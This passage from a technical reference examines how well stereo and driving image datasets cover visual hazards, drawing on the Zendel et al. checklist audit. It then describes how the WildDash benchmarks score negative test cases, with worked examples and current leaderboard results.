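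The delay is partly due to the late arrival of the European standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. A system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. One of them could eventually define "sufficiently representative" more precisely, but until then developers have to justify their own minimum for each hazard.

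## What audits found missing in stereo and driving datasets

In 2017, Zendel et al. carried out the most detailed published audit, comparing five groups of stereo datasets with the 117 entries of the AIT group's shorter stereo checklist. Their supplement identifies every accepted or disputed image, so anyone can recount the results. No comparable audit seems to exist for the large driving datasets in use today, so an auditor has to piece together their contents from descriptions, tags and surveys.

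### The five stereo datasets

Zendel et al. first surveyed 28 stereo datasets. The oldest had six images of flat pieces of cardboard, and the newest had more than 100,000 frames of driving scenes. The group recorded each dataset's size, ground truth and type of scene, then searched for hazards only in the public datasets that had ground truth and at least ten images.

This rule excluded some promising datasets. HCI-Robust has 462 images of difficult road scenes but no ground truth. Stixel shows motorways in good and bad weather, but its ground truth is sparse, which is probably why the group left it out. The group also left out SYNTHIA and Oxford RobotCar, which had appeared too recently for it to process their huge numbers of images. RobotCar covers the same route in different seasons and weather. A hazard that the audit reported as missing could therefore be present in a dataset the group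 did not examine.

The five groups were Middlebury (all its datasets), KITTI (both datasets), Sintel (taken from an animated film), Freiburg (computer-generated road scenes and another animated film) and HCI (real road scenes). The analysts skipped a part of Freiburg with flying objects because its scenes were too chaotic to examine in a reasonable time. The last column of the table, calculated from the supplement, also counts entries for which a dataset has only a disputed image.

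| Dataset | Images with ground truth | Content | Entries found | Entries including disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCI | 1,023 | Real, difficult road scenes | 16 | 44 |
| Freiburg | 35,454 | Computer-generated | 16 | 23 |
| Sintel | 1,064 | Computer-generated | 16 | 21 |
| KITTI | 394 | Real road scenes | 14 | 21 |
| Middlebury | 63 | Real indoor scenes | 14 | 23 |

By the published count, the datasets are almost equal, each covering 12% to 14% of the checklist. Freiburg has over 500 times as many images as Middlebury but only two more entries. (KITTI's 12% isn't comparable with its 26.3% in the AIT group's other stereo audit, which used a longer checklist and looser rules.)

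In the last column, HCI has 44 entries, nearly twice as many as any other dataset. HCI is therefore either level with several other datasets or clearly ahead, depending on the rule for accepting images. The supplement doesn't include the reason each image was disputed. HCI may be an excellent source of difficult road scenes whose ground truth needs more work, or the experts may have disagreed about many of its images.

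### The 19 unexplained entries

The total of 76 finds across the five datasets includes many entries more than once. The paper reports 48 different entries as found and 50 as missing from all five datasets, which leaves 19 of the 117 entries unexplained.

The supplement largely solves the puzzle. It lists accepted images for 47 entries, one fewer than the 48 the paper reports, and only disputed images for another 21. The paper counts two of those 21 as missing, entry 6 (a light source and its reflection on the same epipolar line) and entry 259 (a scene with rain or snow in only one half), which leaves exactly 19. The one-entry difference from the paper's count is probably due to a counting error or an image omitted from the lists.

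These 19 entries are easier to fill than the missing ones, because someone has already found a candidate image. For example, entry 998 describes raindrops or scratches in front of the lens that stretch bright lights into long streaks. HCI has a disputed image of this, which a developer could look at before trying to record a new one.

Together, the five datasets cover 40% of the checklist when only accepted images are counted and 58% when disputed images are included. The 58% figure overstates their coverage as a test set because some of the disputed images can't be scored, but it is the better measure of how much of the checklist has been filmed or animated.

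### Where the gaps are

The next table groups the entries by their location in the CV-HAZOP model, again using the lists in the supplement.

| Location | Entries | With an accepted image | With only disputed images | With no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Single objects | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Several objects | 29 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Camera optics and mechanics | 25 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
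| Camera electronics | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 117 | 47 | 21 | 49 |

Lighting is the best-covered location. Two entries are the most widespread, appearing in four of the five datasets each: an overexposed object in an otherwise well-exposed scene, and an object with only one half lit. No entry about the camera's electronics has an accepted image. Researchers usually repair a faulty camera or discard its recordings before publishing a dataset, so this gap is unlikely to close by itself.

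The totals also overstate coverage because they include animation. Fifteen of the 47 entries have an accepted image only in Sintel or Freiburg, which are animated. The only accepted image of fog is a mountain scene from the film behind Sintel, and the only one of particles with motion blur comes from a Freiburg scene called "a rain of stones". Four entries about parts of a scene being out of focus also depend on these two datasets. Animated images have perfect ground truth, but film-makers choose the fog and blur for their appearance, and these effects may differ from those in real camera images. The two datasets with real road scenes, HCI and KITTI, together cover only 24 of the 117 entries, or 21%.

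Reflections are also poorly covered. Of the 16 entries whose parameter is reflectance, only four have an accepted image, and one of those four is for a black object that reflects almost no light. Another five have only disputed images, and HCI includes images for all five.

The three entries relevant to a low sun cover overexposure around a light source, spots of light in the lens, and streaks. HCI has accepted images for all three, Freiburg has them for the first, and KITTI has only a disputed image for the second. These entries accept any light source, even a street lamp at night, so someone would have to open the listed images to find out whether HCI contains a low sun.

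The finds cover fewer scenes than their number suggests. The 76 finds come from 71 images, because some images count for two entries. Five of Sintel's 16 finds come from three frames of one scene. An algorithm that has trouble with that scene for a reason unrelated to the hazards would appear to fail on five hazards.

### The published list of missing cases

Zendel et al. published 32 of the missing cases as suggestions for new datasets, which they think should be more difficult and varied but not necessarily larger. Half are border cases, difficult images on which a system should still give a meaningful result, and half are negative test cases. The table lists eleven of the 32 in simplified wording, with an assessment of whether each also matters for a single camera on a car.

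| Entry | Missing image | Type | Relevant to a single driving camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Several lights at regular intervals on the same epipolar line | Border | No |
| 259 | Rain or snow in one half of the scene only | Border | Yes |
| 479 | A mirror-like object reflects other things on the same epipolar line | Border | Yes, wherever the reflection is |
| 694 | A clear reflection of the recording vehicle near similar-looking objects | Border | Yes, wherever the reflection is |
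| 926 | Dirt on both lenses in different patterns | Border | Yes, as dirt on one lens |
| 245 | A cloud of pollen or small leaves obscures the scene | Negative | Yes |
| 790 | The left and right images are the same | Negative | No |
| 916 | Dust or dried mud blurs part of one camera's image | Negative | Yes |
| 921 | A visible crack across the centre of the lens | Negative | Yes |
| 1094 | One of the two cameras is slightly out of focus | Negative | Yes, as ordinary poor focus |
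| 1166 | Strong static noise in a well-lit scene | Negative | Yes |

Twelve of the 32 cases mention epipolar lines or a difference between the two cameras. Five of them matter only for stereo vision. One is a row of identical street lamps, where the software may match the first lamp in the left image with the second in the right and calculate a wrong distance. A segmentation model only has to recognise each one as a lamp, so the repetition does no harm.

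The other seven also have single-camera versions. A segmentation model does not use epipolar lines, but it can label a reflected car as a real one anywhere in the image. If a developer deleted every entry that mentions epipolar lines, the list would lose most of its reflection hazards.

Some of the 20 cases that don't depend on a second camera are unlikely on a road, such as a camera between two parallel mirrors. Others are ordinary camera problems. Many sensors read an image line by line, which distorts fast-moving objects. Colour fringes appear at edges when a lens bends different colours by different amounts, and many lenses darken the corners of the image. The list also includes an oil slick with coloured rings, which could easily appear on a wet road.

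An auditor should reassess which cases are border cases and which are negative, since Zendel et al. acknowledge that the distinction sometimes depends on the domain. They list dirt on both lenses as a border case but dried mud on one lens as a negative one. A car with mud on part of its lens still has to reach the side of the road, so the most useful response would be a normal result for the clean part of the image and a warning for the rest. Similarly, a car that reported failure whenever its images had slight colour fringes would rarely be able to drive.

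The supplement also lists some relevant gaps that the published selection leaves out. It reports that none of the five datasets has an accepted or disputed image in which a single snowflake or other particle close to the lens resembles an object. The datasets also have no such images of light spreading around the edges of a bright window or of double images produced by the lens.

### Documented conditions in driving datasets

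The evidence for driving datasets is much less detailed. The table combines figures from earlier in this reference with descriptions from two papers. The WildDash 2 paper, by Zendel and colleagues, describes the segmentation datasets. *All You Need for Object Detection*, a 2025 survey by Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, covers nuScenes and the dataset from Waymo, a self-driving car company.

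| Dataset | Size | Documented conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5,000 finely labelled images | Daytime, good or medium weather, very uniform lighting |
| Mapillary Vistas | 20,000 labelled images | Worldwide, mostly daytime and clear weather |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 10,000 labelled images | Indian cities with dense traffic, mainly daylight and clear weather |
| BDD100K | 79,863 training and validation images | Tags for weather and time of day |
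| nuScenes | 40,000 labelled frames from 1,000 scenes | Boston and Singapore, short description of each scene |
| Waymo | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 hours | Several US cities, without rural areas or adverse weather to speak of |

Only BDD100K has tags that allow a count by weather, and the tags show thousands of rainy and snowy images but very few foggy ones. Descriptions of the other datasets use words such as "mostly" and "mainly", which don't rule out rare hazards. If 95% of Mapillary Vistas showed clear daytime scenes, the remaining 5% would still be 1,000 images, enough to contain several rare hazards, and an auditor couldn't tell from the description which ones.

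The Indian Driving Dataset's 10,000 images come from only 150 driving sequences, or about 67 per sequence. Weather seldom changes much during a short drive, so if ten sequences were rainy, their roughly 670 images would show only about ten different examples of rain.

Two papers say Waymo's data has little variety in weather, but neither gives a count. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues recommend other datasets for work on bad weather or rural roads. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, chose to build their dataset on nuScenes partly because they consider Waymo less diverse in its surroundings and lighting. They also say KITTI was recorded in clear conditions. That may be true of the weather, but Zendel et al. accepted KITTI images of a very dark scene, motion blur and lens flare. A general description of the weather is therefore poor evidence that a dataset has no visual hazards.

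Descriptions and tags also tend to favour conditions that are easy to record, such as night, which is obvious in an image and can be inferred from the time of capture. Annotators have to judge whether glare is present, and many datasets have no field for it.

The driving dataset described in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) is better documented. Its data is 84% daytime, 9% night and 7% twilight. The road is dry in 70%, wet in 25%, and covered in snow or ice in 5%. The researchers matched these shares to real driving and took the sun's height into account when splitting the data into training and test sets. That makes low-sun images easier to find, although height alone doesn't show whether the sun was in front of the camera. The published shares also don't include fog or dirt on the lens.

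### Missing or not tagged

It helps to classify each catalogued hazard as found and usable, found but not usable, not found after a search, or unknown. The first three require someone to have searched the dataset. Most of what is published about driving datasets supports only "unknown", which is easy to mistake for "missing".

Heavy snow is effectively missing from Cityscapes because its creators deliberately excluded it. The dataset's labels don't record lighting, so its coverage of low sun is unknown. BDD100K includes fog, but the number of images tagged as foggy is only a minimum because each image can have just one weather tag.

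If a hazard is missing from a dataset, someone has to record and label new images. When nobody knows whether the hazard is there, the developer should search the dataset first, because it may already contain suitable images with ground truth. For most of the hazards below, searching BDD100K or Mapillary Vistas properly is probably cheaper than sending out a car to record new images.

### Glare

Datasets with a separate category for glare are still rare. The GLARE dataset has plenty of sun glare but labels only traffic signs. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a more general but small set of images from a research car with five cameras covering its surroundings. Its 25 scenarios consist of four kinds of route (campus, motorway, residential and rural), each recorded in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, plus the campus in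 ordinary daylight.

This dataset has a category for direct sunlight, which makes it one of the better places to look for a low sun. But sunlight can also be direct when the sun is high or behind the camera, so the category alone doesn't prove that the hazard is present. The dataset also treats each condition separately, so it has no category for sun on a wet road just after rain, when glare comes from above and below at once.

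In WildDash 2, about 15% of the images have some overexposure, though not all of it is glare. There still seem to be few large sets of street images with both pixel-level labels and a separate tag for the sun in front of the camera. Images that show the sun in front of the camera are probably easier to find, for example among BDD100K's clear-weather images from dawn and dusk.

### Occlusion and reflection

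Occlusion is the easiest hazard to find in driving data, because cars and people constantly hide each other in traffic. BDD100K marks partly hidden objects, and nuScenes records how visible each object is. The dense traffic in the Indian Driving Dataset should provide many more examples. In WildDash 2, three quarters of the images have some occlusion.

The remaining problem is ground truth. In the stereo audit, Zendel et al. accepted an image for entry 608, in which nearby objects hide much of what is behind them, only from Middlebury's indoor scenes. HCI has a disputed image from a real road. Road scenes do contain occlusion, so the examples probably failed one of the rules for usable test cases. The corrected KITTI boxes mentioned earlier show the same weakness in ground truth for object detectors.

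Reflections are much harder to assess because hardly anyone tags them. The WildDash 2 paper shows a wet road in the United Arab Emirates that mirrors its surroundings and a night scene in Estonia with a highly reflective bonnet. Datasets with many wet roads should contain more road reflections. A quarter of the data in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* shows wet roads, though a thin film of water doesn't always produce a clear reflection.

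Reflections of people and vehicles in shop windows or glass buildings are probably common in any dataset from a city centre, but neither BDD100K's tags nor the WildDash clusters include them, so their frequency is unknown. If annotators label the glass as "building", the model has to ignore a reflected pedestrian, but if some label the reflection as a person, the model has to detect it instead. An auditor should check how the labels treat reflections before counting any of these images as usable.

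### Weather

Weather coverage has improved the most since the stereo audit. The segmentation dataset ACDC has real images of fog, night, rain and snow, along with images in normal conditions. The WildDash 2 paper also lists Raincouver, Dark Zurich and ADUULM among the datasets that add conditions such as rain, fog, dusk or night.

For object detection, the survey by Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues describes MSU-4S, a 2024 dataset from the area around Michigan State University. It has over 100,000 frames from different seasons, including heavy rain and snow, with weather information for each recording. It has no segmentation labels, and some sequences are only partly labelled. Ithaca365 covers a 15-kilometre route in New York State through all four seasons and logs the weather, but it has only 7,000 frames. Oxford RobotCar has over 100 drives along one route in different weather and more than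 20 million frames, but no semantic labels. Each dataset covers many kinds of weather in very few places, so an auditor who combines them may still have no snow outside North America and Europe.

General driving datasets still contain little fog, as BDD100K's numbers show. The specialised Seeing Through Fog dataset helps fill this gap and distinguishes light from dense fog, which most weather tags do not.

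Combinations of conditions are also hard to find. A dataset may have thousands of rainy images and thousands of night images, but a single list of conditions doesn't show how many were recorded on rainy nights. BDD100K tags weather and time of day separately, so auditors can count its rainy night images.

### Dirty lenses and faulty cameras

WoodScape is the largest change in this group, with 5,000 public images labelled for dirt on the lens. It fills a gap that Zendel et al. listed in 2017, at least for single cameras, although many of its labels are wrong or inconsistent. The dirt labels are enough to test a program that detects dirt, but testing whether a model can still recognise a pedestrian behind the dirt also requires labels for the scene. Those are much harder to produce because the annotator has to look through the same dirt.

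Very few public driving datasets seem to include real images tagged as showing a cracked or scratched lens, poor focus or a noisy sensor. Artificially degraded datasets partly fill the gap. Kumar and colleagues added dirt, water, scratches and WoodScape's dirt patterns to nuScenes images. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 kinds of degradation at five strengths to ten short driving videos.

Real examples of camera faults are scarce. Developers can wait for rain, but few will scratch an expensive lens on purpose or keep driving with one that is out of focus. Public dashcam videos are a possible source because dashcam owners tolerate all kinds of faults. However, a search of videos from over 150 countries for WildDash 2 turned up no frames with strong lens distortion. Car makers probably have better examples if they kept recordings from cameras that drivers brought in for repair.

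### Audits of current driving datasets

No published study seems to have checked BDD100K, nuScenes or Waymo entry by entry against a hazard catalogue, though one may exist under another name or inside a company. Several recent papers are similar enough to be useful.

*Towards Safer Cities*, from October 2026, comes closest to a hazard coverage audit. It starts from the situations a vehicle should handle in a city, compares existing datasets with the conditions those situations require, and uses the gaps to plan new recordings. A hazard coverage audit follows much the same order, but its list describes what can go wrong with an image instead of where and when the vehicle operates. Some information about operating conditions was much easier to obtain from the datasets than the rest, so the paper considers outside sources for the weather and the map.

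The same paper also points out that a model trained on images from passenger cars may do worse on other kinds of vehicles, because the camera is in a different position. Weather tags would not reveal this gap. An auditor checking a dataset for a bus or a delivery robot should therefore treat even a well-covered hazard with caution if all the examples come from cars.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* has a wider scope, covering 78 datasets for 40 tasks. It reports uneven coverage of the tasks, unbalanced data, and inconsistent or insufficient labels. Its classification includes weather, lighting and the road surface, but is organised around things on the road that need attention, so it offers little help with smudges on the windscreen or a failing sensor.

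*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) is closer to the standards that car makers use. It summarises the conditions covered by driving datasets and related studies, and relates them to the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800. These conditions include surroundings, time, weather, geography and traffic complexity. A cracked lens or a noisy sensor doesn't fit any of these headings, so a dataset could do well under all of them and still have no images of the checklist hazards for which the stereo audit found nothing usable.

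## Building a test set from the checklist: WildDash and its negative test cases

A developer who knows which hazards are missing can build a test set around the checklist. Zendel and colleagues did this for WildDash in 2018, using the ten hazard clusters described earlier, and the AIT group followed with the much larger WildDash 2 in 2022. Both include negative test cases, which are images on which a system should report failure. The researchers found no other driving benchmark that scored such images.

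### From dashcam videos to test images

The WildDash images come from dashcam videos on YouTube whose authors had released them under an open licence or gave permission. A video had to face forwards, contain at least one hazard, and include some frames before and after it. (The extra frames would allow a later extension to methods that follow a scene over time.)

Most driving datasets contain whatever a recording car encountered along its route, so they include a low sun only if the route and time of day happened to produce one. WildDash's videos were instead chosen for the hazards they contain. This makes rare hazards more likely to be included, but the number of images with a hazard doesn't show how often drivers meet it.

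From these videos, the researchers picked about 1,800 frames to cover particular hazards across a mix of countries, road layouts, driving situations and seasons. Besides grading severity, they tagged each frame by surroundings (city, suburb, motorway, country road, off-road, tunnel or other) and road shape (straight, curve, junction, roundabout or other). These tags helped them avoid a set in which, say, every image of glare shows a straight motorway. The tags also help explain failures that an auditor might otherwise blame on darkness alone. One of the 2018 models scored 31.3% in cities but only 19.6% in tunnels, which the researchers attribute to darkness, uniform surfaces and a shortage of tunnels in the training data.

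The final selection has 70 public test cases with ground truth and 141 whose ground truth is secret. Competitors can download the images for those 141 cases but have to submit their results to a website for scoring. According to the WildDash changelog, the website has accepted submissions since April 2018. The researchers planned from the start to add more images, especially of severe hazards.

### The larger WildDash 2

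WildDash 2 has 5,032 frames, 4,256 of them public and 776 in the hidden benchmark. Zendel and colleagues searched dashcam videos from over 150 countries, with extra searches for difficult scenes and for regions that other datasets cover poorly. More than 2,000 frames come from places such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. The researchers also made sure that no two frames show overlapping content, so the frames are much closer to independent tests than neighbouring frames from one drive.

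WildDash leaves faces unblurred because a network trained on blurred faces might learn to treat any blurred blob as a face. It complies with data protection rules by restricting access to registered researchers.

The table shows how often each hazard occurs. The "none" column and the approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Cluster | None | Low | High | Frames with high severity |
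|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 50.6% | 43.4% | 6.0% | 300 |
| Coverage | 73.4% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 530 |
| Distortion | 90.5% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Hood | 64.8% | 16.3% | 18.9% | 950 |
| Occlusion | 25.0% | 34.0% | 41.0% | 2,060 |
| Overexposure | 85.0% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 410 |
| Particles | 93.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 95 |
| Underexposure | 87.6% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 340 |
| Variations | 94.3% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 25 |
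| Windscreen | 62.6% | 33.3% | 4.1% | 210 |

Even a search guided by a checklist left three clear gaps at high severity: lens distortion, unusual vehicles or clothing, and particles in the air. The videos contained no strong distortion. The first WildDash had included a few artificially distorted images, but the researchers wanted only real ones for WildDash 2. (The 0.1% may be left over from the first dataset, since the hidden benchmark still contains some of its images.) Unusual vehicles and clothing rarely turned up. Particles are scarce partly because rain is hard to see in still images.

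The gaps matter more in the hidden benchmark, which has less than a sixth of the frames. If the hazards are spread evenly, it has about 15 frames with severe particles, four with very unusual vehicles or clothing, and at most one with strong distortion. A model that passed all 15 particle frames could still fail on up to 18% of images with severe particles.

More searching would probably help with particles, because someone could pick out the moments in the rainy videos when streaks or flakes are visible. It is less promising for distortion, so a developer whose cars have very wide-angle lenses would do better to record images with those lenses. For a low sun, someone still has to look through the roughly 750 frames with some overexposure.

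### The 15 negative test cases

The 141 hidden cases in the first WildDash are all images on which a model should work, so they don't test whether it can detect when it can't work. A disconnected camera may still deliver a picture, and an ordinary segmentation model will assign a street class to every pixel of it. The researchers therefore added 15 negative cases, which brought the benchmark to 156 images.

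The last column of this table suggests how a camera on a car might produce such an image. It isn't part of the benchmark.

| Type | Image | Possible cause in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | Red and blue channels swapped | Software reads the colours in the wrong order |
| Altered scene | Black and white | Camera loses its colour information |
| Altered scene | Upside down | Camera mounted the wrong way up |
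| Altered scene | Colours inverted | Software fault, though an unlikely one |
| Altered scene | Cut up and rearranged | Parts of the image arrive in the wrong order |
| Noise or abstract | Close-up of a white wall | Car parked facing a wall |
| Noise or abstract | Digital reception noise | Bad connection to the camera |
| Noise or abstract | Analogue reception noise | Bad connection to the camera |
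| Noise or abstract | Black image with an error message | Camera disconnected |
| Noise or abstract | Black image with sensor noise | Lens covered |
| Out of scope | Only sky and clouds | Camera knocked out of position |
| Out of scope | Close-up of an anthill | None |
| Out of scope | Group photo indoors | None |
| Out of scope | Aquarium | None |
| Out of scope | Abstract road scene with toys | None |

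WildDash 2 has 144 negative cases. Among them are drone footage, abstract paintings of driving scenes, large image errors and an indoor volleyball match.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Cityscapes leaves pixels out of the score if they fit none of its classes. An image made up entirely of such pixels therefore doesn't affect the score, even if a model labels a whole aquarium "car".

Where a pixel does belong to a class, ordinary scoring counts an "invalid" mark as a missed pixel. Labelling the pixel as "road" instead is a small bet. Let U be the denominator of the IoU for road, which is the number of pixels that either show road or carry that label. If the label is right, the number of correct pixels rises by one while U stays the same, because the pixel was already in U as a miss. The IoU rises by 1/U. If the label is wrong, U grows by one pixel and the IoU falls by about IoU/U,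 which is a smaller change. When p is the probability that the label is right, guessing pays on average if

p > (1 − p) × IoU, or p > IoU / (1 + IoU)

For a class with an IoU of 30%, typical of the 2018 models on WildDash, the threshold is 23%. A developer who wants the best possible score should therefore let the model output labels that are wrong three times out of four. A wrong label adds a false positive, which lowers the score slightly, so the WildDash 2 paper is not quite right to argue that guessing can only raise it.

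### The scoring rule for negative cases

For negative cases, Zendel and colleagues accept either "invalid" or the correct label. They considered it too crude to accept only "invalid", because the border between positive and negative cases is blurred. An upside-down street, for example, is outside the system's specification, but it still contains a road and a sky, and a model that labels them correctly hasn't made a mistake.

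For semantic segmentation, the WildDash FAQ explains how the benchmark scores each pixel of a negative test case. Every negative case has a best-effort label map of what each pixel actually shows. A pixel counts as correct if the model marks it as invalid (the "void" label) or gives it the same class as the map. Unlike in ordinary scoring, pixels whose content fits no class also count, so labelling a fish as a car lowers the score.

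Suppose an upside-down image of a street has 100 pixels, with 40 of road at the top, 30 of buildings in the middle and 30 of sky at the bottom. A model has learned that sky is usually at the top. It labels 20 of the road pixels as sky and 15 of the sky pixels as road, and gets the other 65 right. The IoU is 20/55 for road, 15/50 for sky and 100% for buildings, so the mIoU is about 55%.

Now suppose the developer adds a step that marks uncertain pixels as invalid. It marks 50 pixels, including 30 of the 35 wrong ones and 20 that were right (ten road and ten sky). The other five wrong pixels are road pixels still labelled as sky. Under the WildDash rule, the 50 invalid pixels count as correct, so the IoU is 35/40 for road, 30/35 for sky and 100% for buildings. The mIoU rises to 91%. Ordinary scoring would count all 50 as misses and lower the mIoU to 46%.

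| Output for the upside-down street | Ordinary mIoU | mIoU under the WildDash rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every pixel, 35 of them wrongly | 55% | 55% |
| Marks 50 uncertain pixels as invalid | 46% | 91% |
| Marks the whole image as invalid | 0% | 100% |
| Labels every pixel correctly | 100% | 100% |

The rule is stricter for instance segmentation, because mixing a model's outlines with the correct ones would distort the result. The benchmark fills in the best-effort answer only if the model reports no objects. For panoptic segmentation, it keeps any object that matches a best-effort object of the same class with an IoU above 0.5, and fills in the pixels that the model marked as invalid.

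A model that marked everything as invalid would get 100% on the negative cases and 0% on the rest. WildDash weights the two groups by their share of the hidden benchmark, 18.6% and 81.4%, so the model's overall score would be about 19%. To score well, a model has to work on difficult street images and recognise the ones it can't handle.

As a quick fix for models without an "invalid" class, the FAQ suggests marking pixels as invalid when their confidence falls below a threshold. Some evidence suggests this could work. In 2018, the researchers' best model was much less confident on altered and out-of-scope images than on normal ones. They don't report the same result for noise and abstract images, the ones a faulty camera is most likely to produce.

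### Early results

For the 2018 paper, Zendel and colleagues trained the same network on three sets of street images. The table shows its mIoU on the hidden benchmark and on the negative cases.

| Training data | Benchmark | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Part of Mapillary Vistas, about the size of Cityscapes | 27.4% | 12.9% |
| All 20,000 public Mapillary Vistas images | 29.8% | 27.4% |

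The additional Mapillary images hardly improved the benchmark score but more than doubled the score on negative cases. The gain most likely came from the network labelling people, walls and altered streets more accurately, rather than from detecting images it couldn't handle, because the researchers trained it only on the evaluated street classes and don't mention a confidence threshold. The gain could also come from very few images. WildDash averages the scores of individual images, according to its current FAQ. If it already did so in 2018, two of the 15 negative images going from 0% to 100% would account for nearly all of the gain.

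On upside-down images, the best of the three models labelled the upper part as a patchwork of road and sky, like the model in the example above. On abstract images, noise and fine texture largely determined the labels.

In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues in Zagreb (2019) trained a model to recognise foreign content. They used street images and ImageNet, a large collection of photos of everyday objects and animals, and also pasted small ImageNet pictures into street scenes. One part of the network assigned street classes, and another estimated whether each pixel was foreign. The model marked a pixel invalid if that estimate exceeded a threshold. It scored 54.3% on the WildDash negatives, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier entry, and had the highest score on the positive cases.

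The training made the two-part model worse at labelling streets. In a separate test, its mIoU on WildDash was 47.4%, compared with 49.1% for a comparable model trained without the ImageNet images. But its average precision at telling the pixels of street images from those of LSUN, a collection of photos mostly of rooms and buildings, rose from 55.7% to 99.3% (chance would give about 50%). For animals pasted into a street scene, its average precision was only 46.8%, so recognising a foreign photo is evidently much easier than finding a foreign object in a familiar one.

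For WildDash 2, the researchers used panoptic quality, or PQ, which scores whole segments instead of pixels. A predicted segment counts as a match if it has the same class as a real one and their IoU is above 0.5. Then

PQ = sum of the IoUs of all matches / (matches + ½ × false segments + ½ × missed segments)

If a model finds three of four cars, each with an IoU of 0.8, and reports one car that doesn't exist, its PQ for cars is 2.4 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 60%.

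A model trained on Mapillary Vistas alone had a PQ of 17.1% on the 144 negative cases. After further training on 3,618 WildDash 2 images and an equal number from Mapillary Vistas, it reached 21.1%. Its overall PQ on the benchmark rose from 37.6% to 42.2%, while its PQ on Mapillary's own validation images fell by one point. The public WildDash 2 images don't seem to include any negative cases, so the model probably improved on them without having seen one. The paper doesn't break the result down into correct labels and invalid marks.

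### Objections

Fifteen negative images are too few to rank models. If the benchmark averages over images, each one accounts for almost seven percentage points of the score, so the 1.5-point gap between the two models that Bevandić and colleagues submitted in 2019 is less than a quarter of one image's share. They asked for more negative images, and WildDash 2 largely met that request with 144 cases, each accounting for only about 0.7 points.

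A more serious complaint is that four of the original 15 cases, by the table's assessment, could never occur on a road. One defence of the aquarium is that nobody can list every strange image in advance, and a system that fails to flag an aquarium probably can't recognise unfamiliar scenes in general. But the pasted animals show that passing such a test doesn't prove a system can recognise them. A model that rejects an aquarium may still label an overturned lorry as road. For an auditor with limited time, a covered lens or a broken connection is the better choice, because it tests the same ability and can happen in practice.

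The rule can also reward the wrong behaviour, because it gives full marks both for perfect labels and for marking the image as invalid. If a camera is upside down and the model labels the road perfectly, the car's planning software may look for the road where the sky should be, so marking the image as invalid would be much safer. For a black-and-white image, correct labels are all the car needs, and a system that shut down whenever colour was missing would be a nuisance, or even a danger in fast traffic.

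A developer can fix this by deciding in advance, for each negative case, whether to accept labels or only a failure report. Publishing the share of pixels marked as invalid next to the score would also help, because one model could score 50% on the negative cases by labelling half the content correctly and another by rejecting half of it.

Some participants evidently consider the negative cases unfair, since the FAQ has an entry for this complaint. The answer given is that WildDash tests robustness, not best-case performance, and applies the same metric to everyone. The 18.6% weight is harder to justify, because it reflects how many negative images the researchers collected, not how common or dangerous such situations are on the road.

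Competitors could also cheat, because the FAQ gives the file numbers of all the negative cases. They could mark those files as invalid and score 100%. The rules forbid this, but allow software that detects negative images from their content.

### The leaderboards now

The benchmark's WildDash home page was still online in August 2026. In April, the panoptic leaderboard on the WildDash site listed only three entries.

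| Entry | Overall PQ | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| seamseg_rvcsubset | 27.8% | 32.4% | 15.1% |
| seamseg_mvd_ps | 27.4% | 32.1% | 13.4% |
| EffPS_b1bs4_RVC | 24.2% | 28.2% | 11.2% |

All three do worse on the negative cases than the researchers' own 2022 model, which isn't listed. The site archives older submissions, so the short list doesn't show how many groups have taken part. The list does suggest that few are competing now, so 15.1% isn't a reliable measure of the best that current models can do.

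The semantic leaderboard has attracted more interest. The most recent published comparison appears to be in *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024). These are some of its mIoU results.

| Model | Trained on WildDash 2 | Overall | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | 50.0% | 52.2% | 44.6% |
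| MIX6D | Yes | 48.5% | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| FAN | Yes | 47.5% | 50.8% | 34.4% |
| Uni NLL+ | Yes | 46.9% | 51.6% | 29.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | No | 40.5% | 41.2% | 43.4% |

Some of the Zagreb researchers behind the 2019 model also worked on Uni NLL+. It beats MIX6D on the positive cases but ranks below it overall because of the negative ones. Its paper, *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022), reports that an earlier version had the same problem. Example images suggested that this version found more street classes, such as people and walls, in the negative images than its competitors did. Some of those labels are correct and earn points, but others are presumably wrong.

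The last row of the table shows that a model can do well on negative cases without any training on WildDash 2. Ma and colleagues trained this version on seven datasets, including indoor scenes and everyday objects, and converted every class that WildDash doesn't use to "invalid". If the model labels a sofa as a sofa, the conversion turns that into the right answer. This is a practical way to reject an indoor photo, but it relies on recognising non-street objects that were in the training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle something that none of the seven datasets contains.

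### Unknown objects in later benchmarks

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) objected in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* that the WildDash negatives are strange as whole images, whereas a car is more likely to meet a strange object in an otherwise normal street. They also describe the expected answer as marking the whole image, which overlooks the best-effort labels. Most later benchmarks have followed them in focusing on strange objects in normal scenes.

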